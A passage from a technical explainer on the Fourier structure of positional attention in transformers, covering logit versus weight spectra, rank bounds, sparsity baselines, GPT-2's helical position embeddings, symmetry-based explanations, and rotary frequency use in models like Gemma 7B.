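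The method also cannot separate position from content. It starts from the final attention weights, without averaging rows by offset or splitting the logits, so a peak that follows a particular word contributes to the spectrum in the same way as a fixed preference for an offset. The paper describes no special treatment of the causal mask or the first token. Comparing position schemes doesn't resolve this, because the models also differ in training data and architecture. The paper also lists GPT-2 as having no position encoding, although the standard model has learned position vectors. The band shares are best read as a description of how smooth the attention rows are, regardless of the cause.

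## What does it mean when a few frequencies carry most of a head's pattern?

The meaning depends on whether the Fourier transform was applied to the head's logits or its attention weights. A head can have a single frequency in its logits and many in its attention weights, or the reverse.

### Sparse logits and sparse weights

Place 64 positions on a ring, so that offsets wrap around, and give a head the logits $4\cos(2\pi r/64)$. One frequency holds all the power. The softmax then exponentiates the wave, and the exponential of a cosine has a standard expansion:

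$$e^{A\cos\theta} = I_0(A) + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} I_k(A)\cos k\theta$$

The coefficients $I_k(A)$ are modified Bessel functions, which any numerical library provides. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the weights:

$$a_r \approx \frac{1}{64}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} \frac{I_k(4)}{I_0(4)}\cos\frac{2\pi k r}{64}\Big)$$

The first four ratios $I_k(4)/I_0(4)$ are about 0.86, 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13. Excluding the constant term, the original frequency now has 64% of the power, its double has 28%, and its triple has 7%. The attention is still broad, with a peak weight of 0.075.

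As the amplitude $A$ grows, the peak narrows and more harmonics appear, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{A}$. At the extreme, the head puts all its attention on one offset $r_0$, and every frequency contributes equally:

$$a_r = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n/2-1}\cos\frac{2\pi k(r-r_0)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\cos\pi(r-r_0)$$

This spectrum is flat whatever $r_0$ is, so a perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends 20 tokens back have the same spectrum and differ only in their phases, $-2\pi k r_0/n$.

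Attention weights with only a few frequencies can't be sharply concentrated on one offset. The weights over $n$ positions are positive and sum to one, so no wave can have an amplitude above $2/n$. Adding $K$ waves to the mean weight of $1/n$ gives a weight of at most $(2K+1)/n$. With three waves on 64 positions, that is 7/64, or about 0.11. Waves in the logits have no such limit, so three of them can put most of the attention on one offset, as an example below shows.

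Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse logits either. If the weights are proportional to $1 + 0.99\cos\theta$, they contain one frequency, but their logarithm has only 77% of its power at that frequency. Most of the rest comes from the logarithm's steep dip where the weights approach zero. For understanding how a head computes, it is more useful to look for sparsity in the logits, because the head adds its waves together before the softmax.

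### Why narrow patterns are expensive for slow waves

If a head's logit is 3 higher at one offset than at its neighbours, each neighbour gets about 5% as much attention as the peak. A wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$ falls by $A(1-\cos\omega)$ one step from its peak. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression in a proof that a RoPE head can attend to its own position, or to the previous one, with a weight as close to 1 as desired. The head in the proof works like the one Wendler built by hand, and its pattern becomes sharper as the query and key vectors get longer.

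The required amplitude depends heavily on the period:

| Period in positions | Amplitude for a gap of 3 | Other offsets tied with the peak, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 623 | 0 |
| 32 | 156 | 1 |
| 16 | 39 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |

Doubling the period roughly quadruples the amplitude, because $1-\cos\omega$ is close to $\omega^2/2$ for slow waves.

In Gemma 7B, a large language model, Barbero and colleagues found a head in which each token attends almost entirely to itself. None of the head's frequency pairs had query or key vectors longer than about 10. Gemma's heads have 256 coordinates, so with the usual division by $\sqrt{256} = 16$, one pair can have an amplitude of at most about 6. That amplitude produces a gap of 2.9 at RoPE's fastest frequency, 1 radian per token, but only 0.03 at a period of 64 tokens. The head relies mostly on the fastest pairs.

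The last column of the table shows the problem with the fast wave. A wave of period 4 peaks at 16 of the 64 offsets, so with an amplitude of 3, each of them gets a weight of only 0.057. A second frequency can break the tie. If it completes an odd number of cycles over the ring, the 16 tied offsets fall at 16 evenly spaced points of its cycle, and the nearest other tied offset is a sixteenth of a turn from the peak. A gap of 3 between that offset and the peak requires an amplitude of 39 for any odd number of cycles.

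Adding a third frequency greatly reduces the amplitude the pattern needs. With periods of 4, 16 and 64, the waves work like the digits of a number in base 4. The fast wave leaves 16 candidates, the middle wave reduces them to 4, and the slow wave reduces them to 1. Each wave only has to separate points a quarter of a turn apart, so an amplitude of 3 is enough for each.

| Periods | Amplitudes | Weight on the chosen offset |
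|---|---|---|
| 64 | 623 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 4 and 64 | 3 and 39 | 0.83 |
| 4, 16 and 64 | 3, 3 and 3 | 0.76 |

Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE wave never returns exactly to its peak, but comes arbitrarily close if the context is long enough. The fastest pair comes close after just 44 tokens, when it has turned 44 radians, or 0.018 radians more than seven full turns. Its wave would need an amplitude of about 19,000 to be 3 below its peak at that point. In a head with $d = 64$, the second-fastest pair is about a quarter-turn from its own peak after 44 tokens, so an amplitude of 3 is enough.

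A head that attends sharply benefits from combining several frequencies, including fast ones, while one slow wave can be enough for a broad head. *AdaRoPE* proves part of this with a theorem that limits the range of a head's frequencies according to the width of its attention window.

Nearly identical attention can also come from very different logit spectra. A head with a logit of 10 at offset 1 and 0 at the other 63 offsets puts a weight of 0.997 on offset 1, and its logit spectrum is flat. A head whose logits are the sum of three waves of amplitude 10, with periods 4, 16 and 64 and peaks at offset 1, puts a weight above 0.999 on that offset, but its spectrum has only three frequencies. The two heads' logits differ by as much as 25 at offsets that receive almost no attention. These differences change the logit spectrum, so the spectrum partly reflects logits that have almost no effect on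 the output.

### How many frequencies a head can have

The size of a head limits the number of waves in its logits. Expand a wave in the offset by the angle-difference formula:

$$\cos(\omega(i-j)+\varphi) = \cos(\omega i+\varphi)\cos\omega j + \sin(\omega i+\varphi)\sin\omega j$$

Each term is a function of the query position times a function of the key position, so each is a rank-one matrix over positions. The wave is the sum of the two terms and has rank 2 (the rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows). On a ring, waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so their ranks add. A circulant kernel with $K$ frequencies has rank $2K$, plus 1 each for the constant and the alternating wave if present, which $K$ doesn't count.

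The logit matrix is also a product of an $n \times d$ matrix of queries and a $d \times n$ matrix of keys, so its rank is at most $d$. Hence

$$2K \le d, \qquad K \le \frac{d}{2}$$

A head with 64 coordinates can use at most 32 of the 63 ordinary frequencies available on 128 wrapped positions. With 8 coordinates, the limit is 4. If four frequencies carry all the power in an 8-coordinate head, the head is using as many as it can, and training may not have favoured sparsity. RoPE has the same limit by construction, since it uses $d/2$ frequency pairs for $d$ coordinates. The three-wave head above needs only six coordinates.

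Learned position vectors can lower the limit further, because the rank of the kernel can't exceed the number of dimensions the vectors span. Song and Zhong estimate that they span about 11 dimensions in GPT-2, averaged across layers and counting only directions that stand out from noise. This leaves room for five or six strong frequencies, so a count of five in GPT-2 should be compared with six rather than with the 32 that a head's 64 coordinates would allow.

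The derivation depends on positions forming a ring. On an ordinary sequence, a head's logits can fall steadily with distance, as in $-\lambda(i-j) = -\lambda i + \lambda j$. The first term is constant along each row and drops out in the softmax, so the head needs only the second, which has rank one. But a DFT of $-\lambda r$ over 64 offsets has power at every frequency, with 61% at the lowest, because the DFT treats the offsets as a loop and the values jump where the ends meet. A head in a causal model can therefore have more than $d/2$ DFT frequencies without contradicting the derivation.

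The rank limit may also help explain which frequencies remain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) starts from an ideal pattern in which each point on a ring resembles only its neighbours. The similarity matrix is circulant, so its best low-rank approximation by least squares keeps the largest Fourier coefficients and drops the rest. The result has ripples on either side of the peak, which engineers call ringing. The paper's example reduces 150 dimensions to 5, enough for the constant and two frequencies.

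This kind of structure appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model, in the vectors that represent how many characters the current line of text contains. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance of the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as possible. These are character counts, not token positions, so the result bears on attention kernels only by analogy. But it supports the idea that a few frequencies can be what remains of a smooth pattern when a model has few dimensions in which to represent it.

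Having only a few dimensions is not enough to produce waves, though, since a curve in that space can have many shapes. In the appendix, Gurnee and colleagues point out that, unlike most such curves, the Fourier version has a single linear map that slides every point along the curve by the same amount. A head that attends to the same offset at every position needs such a map, because it applies the same query and key matrices everywhere.

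### Measures and baselines

To measure sparsity, first convert the amplitudes into shares of the power, leaving out the constant:

$$p_k = \frac{A_k^2}{\sum_m A_m^2}$$

(The alternating wave counts double, because its mean square is $A^2$ rather than $A^2/2$.) The top-$k$ share is the sum of the $k$ largest values. It is easy to read, but someone has to choose $k$. The participation ratio avoids the choice:

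$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

If $K$ frequencies have equal power and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $K$. Unequal shares lower it. For several kernels on 64 wrapped positions, the measures come out as follows:

| Logits | Top 1 | Top 3 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random values | 13% | 30% | 16 |
| One spike | 3% | 10% | 32 |
| Decay with distance, $e^{-\lvert r\rvert/8}$ | 76% | 97% | 1.6 |
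| Periods 4 and 64, amplitudes 3 and 39 | 99% | 100% | 1.01 |
| Periods 4, 16 and 64, amplitudes 3 | 33% | 100% | 3 |

The random values (averages over independent normal draws) show how much concentration appears by chance. Three of 32 frequencies would hold about 9% of the power if all were equal, but selecting the three largest in each random draw raises the average to 30%. Almost any smooth kernel has a share well above 30%. The decaying kernel, for example, has 97% of its power in three frequencies even though it has no repeating pattern.

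Both measures understate the importance of the fast wave in the fourth row. It has only 0.6% of the power, so by either measure the head appears to have one frequency, but removing the fast wave lowers the weight on the chosen offset from 0.83 to 0.25. One way to catch such cases is to also transform the differences between neighbouring logits. This multiplies each amplitude by $2\sin(\omega/2)$, which favours fast waves and raises the fast wave's share to 55%.

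Song and Zhong use a related measure, the share of power in the lowest $K \times K$ coefficients of a two-dimensional cosine transform. This share reflects concentration at low frequencies rather than sparsity, so a head with two high-frequency waves would score near zero. It also includes the constant term, which alone accounts for 84.0% of the power in GPT-2's full logit matrix. The score at $K = 10$ is 91.2%, so only about 45% of the remaining power is in the low-frequency block.

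Song and Zhong trained a small transformer with four layers and four heads on written addition and measured the similarities between its average position vectors. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for around 50% of the power in those similarities, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. Position vectors are therefore not always smooth, but the rest of the power could still be in a few higher frequencies.

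A natural baseline is the same architecture before training. For RoPE, Barbero and colleagues prove that independent Gaussian queries and keys have an expected logit of zero at every distance. An untrained head of this kind has almost no positional kernel, so its power shares reflect sampling noise. A plot should therefore show total power along with the shares. If the spectrum comes from attention weights, an untrained model can show more concentration than a trained one. In the wavelet study, the untrained Pythia model had a larger share of its power in the lowest band than the trained model did.

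Untrained heads do not control for smoothness, which training can produce without selecting particular frequencies. A stricter baseline uses smooth random kernels of equal rank:

1. Count the frequencies that the head could use, which is at most $d/2$, or fewer if the position vectors span fewer dimensions.
2. Draw random amplitudes for that many frequencies, starting from the lowest, and make them shrink as frequency rises.
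3. Adjust the rate of shrinkage until neighbouring logits differ as much, relative to total power, as they do in the trained head.
4. Compare the participation ratio of the trained head with those of many such kernels.

Step 3 matches smoothness with a single number because matching the correlation between logits at every distance would reproduce the trained head's spectrum and leave nothing to compare. If the trained head still has a lower participation ratio than nearly all the random kernels, rank and smoothness don't fully explain its sparsity, and something in the data or the training probably explains the rest.

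### What a sparse spectrum leaves open

A head with a few strong frequencies does not necessarily attend periodically. The slowly decaying kernels that Gibson found in GPT-2 Small's first layer would probably score as Fourier-sparse because they are smooth. A wave whose period is longer than the sequence never repeats within it, and faster waves can cancel each other at every peak but one, as in the three-wave head. Higher attention at several offsets spaced one wavelength apart would be evidence that a head attends periodically.

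Sparsity doesn't make content irrelevant either. The analysis removes content before computing the positional kernel, so the kernel's spectrum can't indicate how much content matters. Song and Zhong also report that, once the constant is removed, the lowest ten frequencies hold about 99.8% of the power in GPT-2's position-with-position term, compared with the 45% for the full logits. Much of the softmax's input therefore lacks the extreme smoothness of the positional part.

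One head in Gemma 7B mixes the two within its frequency pairs. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues find strong activity at the highest frequencies, which single out the previous position, and in a narrow low-frequency band, which they believe handles the start marker. From the spectrum alone, a reader could mistake this for a head that always attends to the previous token.

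*FASA* (2026) reports a different kind of sparsity in Qwen2.5, a family of large language models. It scores each frequency pair on what it calls contextual agreement, and a few pairs dominate across many heads. The pattern looks similar across model sizes and after fine-tuning for long contexts, and *FASA* concludes that it is a universal property of RoPE. The fine-tuning comparison is weak evidence for this because it covers only two variants of one 14-billion-parameter model. The score also measures the head's behaviour in particular contexts, so a dominant pair could be matching content or measuring distance.

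Finally, a clear pattern may do little for the model. If the head's output is small, or other heads supply the same information, the model may work equally well without the head. A possible example is the Gemma head in which each token attends to itself. It is in the last layer and seems to duplicate the residual connection, which already carries each token's vector forward. Barbero and colleagues don't settle why the model learned this head, but suggest it may be a training "bug". Frequency ablation can test whether the model needs a head's frequencies, but it requires its own baseline. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count dimensions from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random dimensions.

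## Why do learned position vectors turn into slow waves?

Learned position vectors start out random. After training on ordinary text, neighbouring vectors are usually similar, and the whole set varies in slow waves along the sequence. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2, whose smallest version has 1,024 position vectors of 768 coordinates each.

### The helix in GPT-2

In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (July 2023), Yedidia computed the principal components of these vectors, the directions in which they vary most. In GPT-2 Small, three components account for 90% of the variance. Plotted along those three, the vectors trace a helix as position increases.

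A helix has a short formula:

$$h(i) = (R\cos\omega i,\ R\sin\omega i,\ c\,i)$$

The first two coordinates form the same kind of pair that Vaswani and colleagues used in their fixed vectors, so a head can combine them into a single wave in the offset. The third is a ramp, which lets a head favour later keys over earlier ones. In GPT-2 Small the wave repeats about every 512 positions, so the helix makes roughly two turns over the full context.

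Yedidia plotted the position vectors of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford trained, and found a clear helix in all but the largest, GPT-2 XL. The Stanford helices are less smooth and have more loops. The only difference in training that Yedidia knew of was the data, so the GPT-2 design alone probably doesn't determine the wavelength. The first and last positions, 0 and 1023, are outliers, and in OpenAI's models the first hundred or so positions stray from the curve. Yedidia did not explain what causes the helix.

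A random walk in many dimensions, where each position vector is the previous one plus a random step, also has principal components close to sinusoids, and the first three hold about 83% of the variance. So neither the smooth curves nor the 90% is strong evidence of a helix on its own. But the random walk's first three components complete half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles over the sequence, while a helix has two components with the same frequency, a quarter-cycle apart, which are less likely to arise by chance.

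### Smoothness beyond the first layer

Song and Zhong looked for the same structure at every layer, using the averages over texts described earlier. Their positional part therefore includes whatever position information the model adds after the input. They estimated how many dimensions this part occupies and how large it is compared with all the variation in the activations, where 1 means that position accounts for the strongest direction entirely. The averages across layers were as follows:

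| Model | Source of position | Dimensions | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer model trained on Shakespeare | Learned vectors | 7.9 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | Penalty on distance | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 |

In GPT-2, the similarities between the normalized position vectors are very smooth. The lowest $3 \times 3$ block of coefficients in the two-dimensional cosine transform has 95.4% of the power, and the lowest $5 \times 5$ block has 98.2%. Passing the vectors through a head's query and key matrices hardly changes these shares (96.5% and 98.8%). Song and Zhong also measured GPT-2 on computer code instead of web text, and BLOOM on random tokens. The lowest ten frequencies still held 99.5% of the power in GPT-2 and 95.6% in BLOOM, so the smoothness comes mostly from the models' weights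 rather than from the texts used to measure it.

BLOOM and Llama 2 have no learned position vectors, though, so their smooth positional parts must come from something else, possibly causal attention. At position $t$, a head that attends evenly to all tokens so far gives the first token a weight of $1/t$. If the first token has an unusual value vector, as a start marker often does, the head's average output changes smoothly with position. Smoothness in later layers is therefore weak evidence about how training shapes learned position vectors.

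Song and Zhong argue that residual connections don't explain why the pattern persists from layer to layer in GPT-2. Between the input and the next layer, the vectors grow more than tenfold in length, and their new directions are almost unrelated to their old ones. But this test uses the whole vector, which contains token information as well as position. The positional part changes less. At layer 2, its three main directions are within about 10 degrees of those at the input, although the helix has a different shape. Residual connections may well preserve the subspace these directions span, even if later layers change the helix's shape within it.

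The learned vectors also differ from the fixed sinusoids of Vaswani and colleagues. The fixed vectors include fast waves, so each vector is much more similar to itself than to its neighbours, and a plot of all the similarities has a sharp spike along the diagonal. GPT-2's learned vectors have no such spike and occupy fewer dimensions. They also have more of their power at low frequencies, and their waves are mainly at the slow end of the fixed vectors' range.

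### From smooth vectors to local attention

A theorem by Song and Zhong connects smoothness with slow waves. Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities between $T$ position vectors, and let $\Delta^{(m)}$ be the largest entry after taking $m$ rounds of differences along both rows and columns, with distances scaled by $T$. (They reflect the matrix at its edges first.) Then vectors built from the $k$ slowest cosines can reproduce $G$ with an error of at most

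$$\frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\Delta^{(m)}$$

The error here is the largest singular value of the difference between the two matrices, divided by $T$. If the second differences are bounded, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound on this error to a quarter. A few slow waves are therefore enough to approximate smooth similarities. The theorem assumes this smoothness and does not explain why training produces it.

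They also use smoothness to explain why so many heads attend to nearby tokens. If a head's positional logits are smooth and peak at the query's own position, the positions just before it must also have high logits. In GPT-2, the positional logits of more than 43% of heads peak at the query's own position for over 80% of query positions.

A head can meet this criterion without having a peak that follows the query. The causal mask hides later keys, so a head whose logits rise along the sequence (a ramp) always has its highest visible logit at the query itself. If every head had a ramp and the sign of each slope were random, half of them would pass. For this test, Song and Zhong also added back the global mean because it helped heads meet the criterion. This restored the preference among keys that all queries share. In most first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small, the constant part of the query produces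 a ramp, giving keys a logit that rises steadily with position. The 43% therefore probably includes many heads with ramps as well as heads with peaks that follow the query.

A smooth peak can also be wide. With a single wave that has a period of 512 positions and an amplitude of 5, the attention weight falls by half only after about 43 tokens. Smoothness can therefore explain why attention is higher within the current paragraph, but not why it is higher on the previous token than on the one before it.

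### The explanation by symmetry

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for waves without first assuming that the vectors are smooth. It studies words such as months and years. Language models represent the twelve months as a circle and historical years as a curved line, and the paper derives both shapes from how often the words occur together.

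The derivation starts with word embedding algorithms, such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence counts. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that these algorithms approximately factorize the matrix

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The dot product of two word vectors approximates the corresponding entry of $M$. If the vectors have only $d$ dimensions, they keep the $d$ largest eigenvectors of $M$, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

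Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. April and June then have the same entry as September and November. The months wrap around, so their part of $M$ is circulant, and its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves, as shown earlier for attention kernels. With enough dimensions, the vector for month $x$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi x}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi x}{12},\ \dots\big)$$

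where $\lambda_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of the co-occurrence pattern at frequency $k$. The first pair draws the circle. Symmetry alone makes the components waves, but it doesn't make them slow. The slow ones come first only if the coefficients fall as frequency rises, which happens when co-occurrence declines gradually with distance. In Wikipedia, an exponential decline fits both months and years well.

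The decaying kernel from the earlier comparison of spectra, $e^{-|r|/8}$ on a ring of 64 points, shows how quickly the waves shrink as frequency rises. When this kernel is the matrix to factorize, the slowest pair of waves accounts for 42% of the variance of the resulting vectors, excluding the constant. The next two pairs account for 19% and 10%. A model limited to six dimensions would keep only these three frequencies.

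The same three frequencies hold 97% of the power in the kernel but 71% of the variance of the vectors, because the variance is proportional to the eigenvalues, while the power in a matrix of dot products is proportional to their squares. The 95–99% that Song and Zhong found in GPT-2's similarities therefore makes the vectors look more concentrated in a few frequencies than they are.

Years don't wrap around, and neither do token positions. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for an exponential decline, $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, with the years spread evenly from $x=-1$ to $x=1$. In the limit of many years, the components alternate between sines and cosines,

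$$a_1\sin k_1x,\quad a_2\cos k_2x,\quad a_3\sin k_3x,\ \dots \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

after subtracting each wave's mean and scaling it to a standard size. The frequencies $k_n$ increase with $n$, so slower waves again have larger amplitudes. But the waves no longer complete whole numbers of cycles, and each frequency has one component instead of a sine and cosine pair. Plotting one component against another gives a looping figure, which Karkada and colleagues found in vectors trained on Wikipedia. The predicted shapes also match the internal representations of large language models.

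The waves are hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia matrix and trained 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. Many other words depend on the season ("ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August"), and together they produce large eigenvalues that barely change when the 144 entries are deleted.

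### Applying it to token positions

Karkada and colleagues don't study token positions, so extending their result to position vectors is an inference, though a reasonable one. Language models usually train on long passages with arbitrary starting points, so the relation between tokens at positions 200 and 210 is on average the same as between tokens at 700 and 710. A head that uses this relation needs positional logits that depend mainly on distance. These logits are products of the position vectors with trained matrices, so learning the vectors is similar to the factorization problem for the months of the year, with a useful attention kernel in place of the co-occurrence matrix.

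Position also has few dimensions to use in GPT-2 Small, where each token's vector has to carry both word and position. Setting the position vectors to zero outside the 60 most position-sensitive coordinates hardly changes the model's loss. The token embeddings lie mostly outside those coordinates, and Yedidia found that they also vary little in the three directions of the helix.

The irregular ends of the helix also fit the explanation. The symmetry fails at the first positions because they have few earlier tokens to attend to and because position 0 often holds a start marker. Leaving out the first 100 positions removes the irregularity from OpenAI's helices.

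Still, GPT-2 learns its position vectors together with every head and layer, not by factorizing a fixed matrix, and different heads may benefit from different kernels. The theorem for months does not cover that process. A direct test would be to train small models on artificial texts whose statistics depend on distance in a known way, and check whether the position vectors follow the predicted spectrum.

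### Why truncation leaves ripples

If a model has to drop most of the waves in a narrow peak, the remaining waves can't cancel each other away from the peak. For a very narrow peak on a ring, all frequencies have nearly equal strength. Keeping the constant and the two slowest frequencies takes five dimensions and gives the similarity

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos2\theta}{5}$$

for two points an angle $\theta$ apart. It starts at 1, falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side. On a ring of 150 points, a point is therefore least similar to those about 44 steps away, and more similar to the points beyond them. This is the ringing mentioned earlier.

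Gurnee and colleagues found the same rise and fall among the vectors that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters in a line. Similarity is high between vectors for nearby counts, negative between those further apart, and positive again between those further still. This ringing grows stronger over the first few layers as the model's estimate of the count gets more precise, as expected if a sharper peak is truncated to fit into few dimensions. The ringing also carries over into the logits of heads that compare the character count with the line width, but the softmax suppresses the weaker side peaks.

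Ringing can appear without exact Fourier waves. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and assigned them an order around a ring. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in that order and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in their similarities, although waves were not built into the simulation. Rings are therefore evidence that points are crowded into a few dimensions, and testing for Fourier waves requires a separate fit. In Haiku, the Fourier fit mentioned earlier does slightly worse than the principal components, partly because the model represents large counts less precisely than small ones, which makes the symmetry between counts only approximate.

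Crowding may also explain why position vectors curve. A straight line would be the simplest way to represent a number, but layer normalization removes most of the information in a vector's length. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a ray covers at most half a turn once its points are projected onto a sphere, so 150 counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep its points at similar lengths and still separate neighbours. Many curves other than waves would also do this, but waves have the additional advantage of the linear shift described earlier.

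### One period and many phases

The raw coordinates of GPT-2 Small's position vectors fit the symmetry explanation less neatly than the helix does. Among the 60 coordinates with the most position information, some rise or fall almost linearly along the whole sequence. The others are waves that all have a period of 512 positions, with phases spread almost evenly over the cycle. These waves consist of nearly straight segments, so they look more like zigzags than sines.

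The many phases are consistent with the helix. At a given frequency, a wave with any phase is a mixture of the same cosine and sine, so dozens of such coordinates span only two dimensions. The ramps add the helix's third dimension. The straight segments also make little difference to a power spectrum. A perfect zigzag has 98.6% of its power at its basic frequency and 1.2% at three times that frequency, so it would look almost the same as a sine in a table of power shares.

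But the single period is a problem for the simplest version of the symmetry explanation. For an exponential decline on a sequence with ends, the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives a first component with between half a cycle and one cycle over the sequence, a second with between 1 and about 1.4 cycles, and a third with between 1.5 and 2. No two have the same frequency. GPT-2 Small has a ramp, which could count as half a cycle, and a pair of components with two cycles each. The slower waves with one and one and a half cycles seem to be missing, or at least to have much less weight.

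A kernel that doesn't decline exponentially could have its largest coefficient at two cycles, and symmetry would still produce waves. Other pressures in training could also matter. Factorizing a matrix doesn't by itself make the waves line up with individual coordinates or have straight segments, because any rotation of the vectors gives the same dot products. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which sets a random 10% of the coordinates to zero at each step. Storing the same few functions many times, with different phases, might protect position information from this noise. This is a guess, but one could test it by training the same small model with and without dropout.

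### Previous-token heads without precise position vectors

Averaging GPT-2 Small's position vectors over groups of ten neighbours, so that positions 40 to 49, for example, all have the same vector, hardly changes the model's output on example prompts. Its main previous-token heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4, also keep their attention patterns. Groups of 20 work too, but performance starts to break down with groups of around 50 to 100. For short distances, these results count against the suggestion that the helix exists because it lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens by rotating the query.

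In Fourier terms, this averaging is a filter that completely removes a wave with a period of ten positions but reduces the amplitude of a wave with a period of 512 by less than 0.1%. So these heads don't need fast waves in the stored vectors, or a slow wave that distinguishes neighbouring positions. The evidence is a few prompts and attention plots, so it doesn't rule out smaller losses elsewhere.

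The heads get the missing precision from the causal mask. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, and their outputs depend on how many tokens came before, which later heads can use. Blocking every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers makes the previous-token head in layer 4 lose its clean pattern, even with the original position vectors.

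The head in layer 2 shows how slow waves can still help pick out the previous token. Its logits rise steadily towards later positions instead of peaking at the previous token, and the mask removes every key after the query. The query's own token would then have the highest logit, but the head gives a low logit to tokens that match the query, so the previous token ends up with the highest.

This design makes much better use of a slow wave, because a wave is flat at its peak and steepest a quarter of a cycle away. With a wave of period 512, a head that uses the peak needs an amplitude of about 40,000 to put the previous token 3 logits above the token before it, while a head that uses the slope needs only about 245. That is still large, but the ramp can supply part of the slope. The drawback is a messier attention pattern. The similar head in layer 3 gives the previous token only about twice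 as much attention as all other tokens combined.

In the layer-4 head the ratio is about 100 to 1. Its logits still have a distinct peak at offset 1, and the head seems to combine signals that the earlier previous-token heads leave in each token's vector. Averaging the positional part of the activations in groups of ten just before the layer-2 head badly damages that head's pattern, because it also removes the precision that the first layers added. Doing the same just before the layer-4 head does little harm. For the layer-4 head, we can therefore infer little about the waves in the stored vectors, even from a sharp positional pattern in the logits.

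### Small models with faster or rougher vectors

A smaller model does find single positions from its position vectors. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines two heads in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Both heads are in the first layer, so no earlier head can supply them with position information. The test runs the model on random tokens with only position vectors, with only token embeddings, and with both.

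With position vectors alone, the previous-token head puts almost all its attention one token back. The look-back-two head has a broader peak, with weights of about 0.59 two tokens back, 0.28 one back and 0.10 three back. With token embeddings alone, the logits are nearly constant except for a high value at the start marker. With both, the previous-token head splits most of its attention between the start marker and the previous token, and the look-back-two head spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

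These position-only weights are probably sharper than the positional part of the normal computation. If the model normalizes each vector's length before the head, removing the token embedding makes the position vector longer after normalization. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, adding the token embedding back halves the position-with-position logits, because the positional parts of the query and key each shrink by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The three weights would change from 0.59, 0.28 and 0.10 to about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.20, ignoring the other positions.

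Even so, a slow wave is a poor explanation for this peak. The position-only logit two tokens back is on average about 1.26 above its two neighbours. A single wave with a period of 512 would need an amplitude of about 17,000 to produce a peak that sharp, while a wave with a period of 8 would need only about 4.3. So this model's position vectors almost certainly have faster components that its heads use, although the study does not compute a spectrum.

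Other small models have learned vectors with no visible waves. Liu, in *Sparse attention 4* (January 2026), trained a one-layer model with two-dimensional embeddings to read four tokens and copy the third. The vector for the third position moved in one direction and the other three in the opposite direction. The head's query-key matrix reverses signs along that line, so the last position attends to the third. The model predicts only at the last position, so it never has to apply the same shift anywhere else. Symmetry is therefore no reason to expect waves here, and they would be hard to recognize with only four positions.

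Song and Zhong's addition model is a more informative case. Its sequences had up to 33 characters, and its position vectors were much less smooth than GPT-2's. In a written sum, each digit of the answer depends on the digits in the same place in the two numbers. Within one sum, every digit of the answer is the same distance from its matching digit in a given number, but attending one position too far gives the wrong digit. Useful attention is therefore sharply peaked instead of declining gradually, and the slow waves lose their advantage. Song and Zhong also trained a version with RoPE in place of the learned vectors, and its logits were just as uneven.

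## Which rotary frequencies do trained heads use?

Each RoPE frequency pair adds one wave of fixed frequency to a head's logits, so training determines only which waves are large, where they peak, and how much they vary with the tokens.

Nearly all the measurements come from large language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small models may use their frequencies differently.

### Fast pairs in Gemma 7B

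In 2024, Barbero and colleagues measured how much Gemma 7B uses each of its 128 frequency pairs. They ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the lengths of the query and key vectors in each pair over the 16 heads of each layer. A pair with short vectors has a small amplitude, so it can't have much effect on the attention scores.

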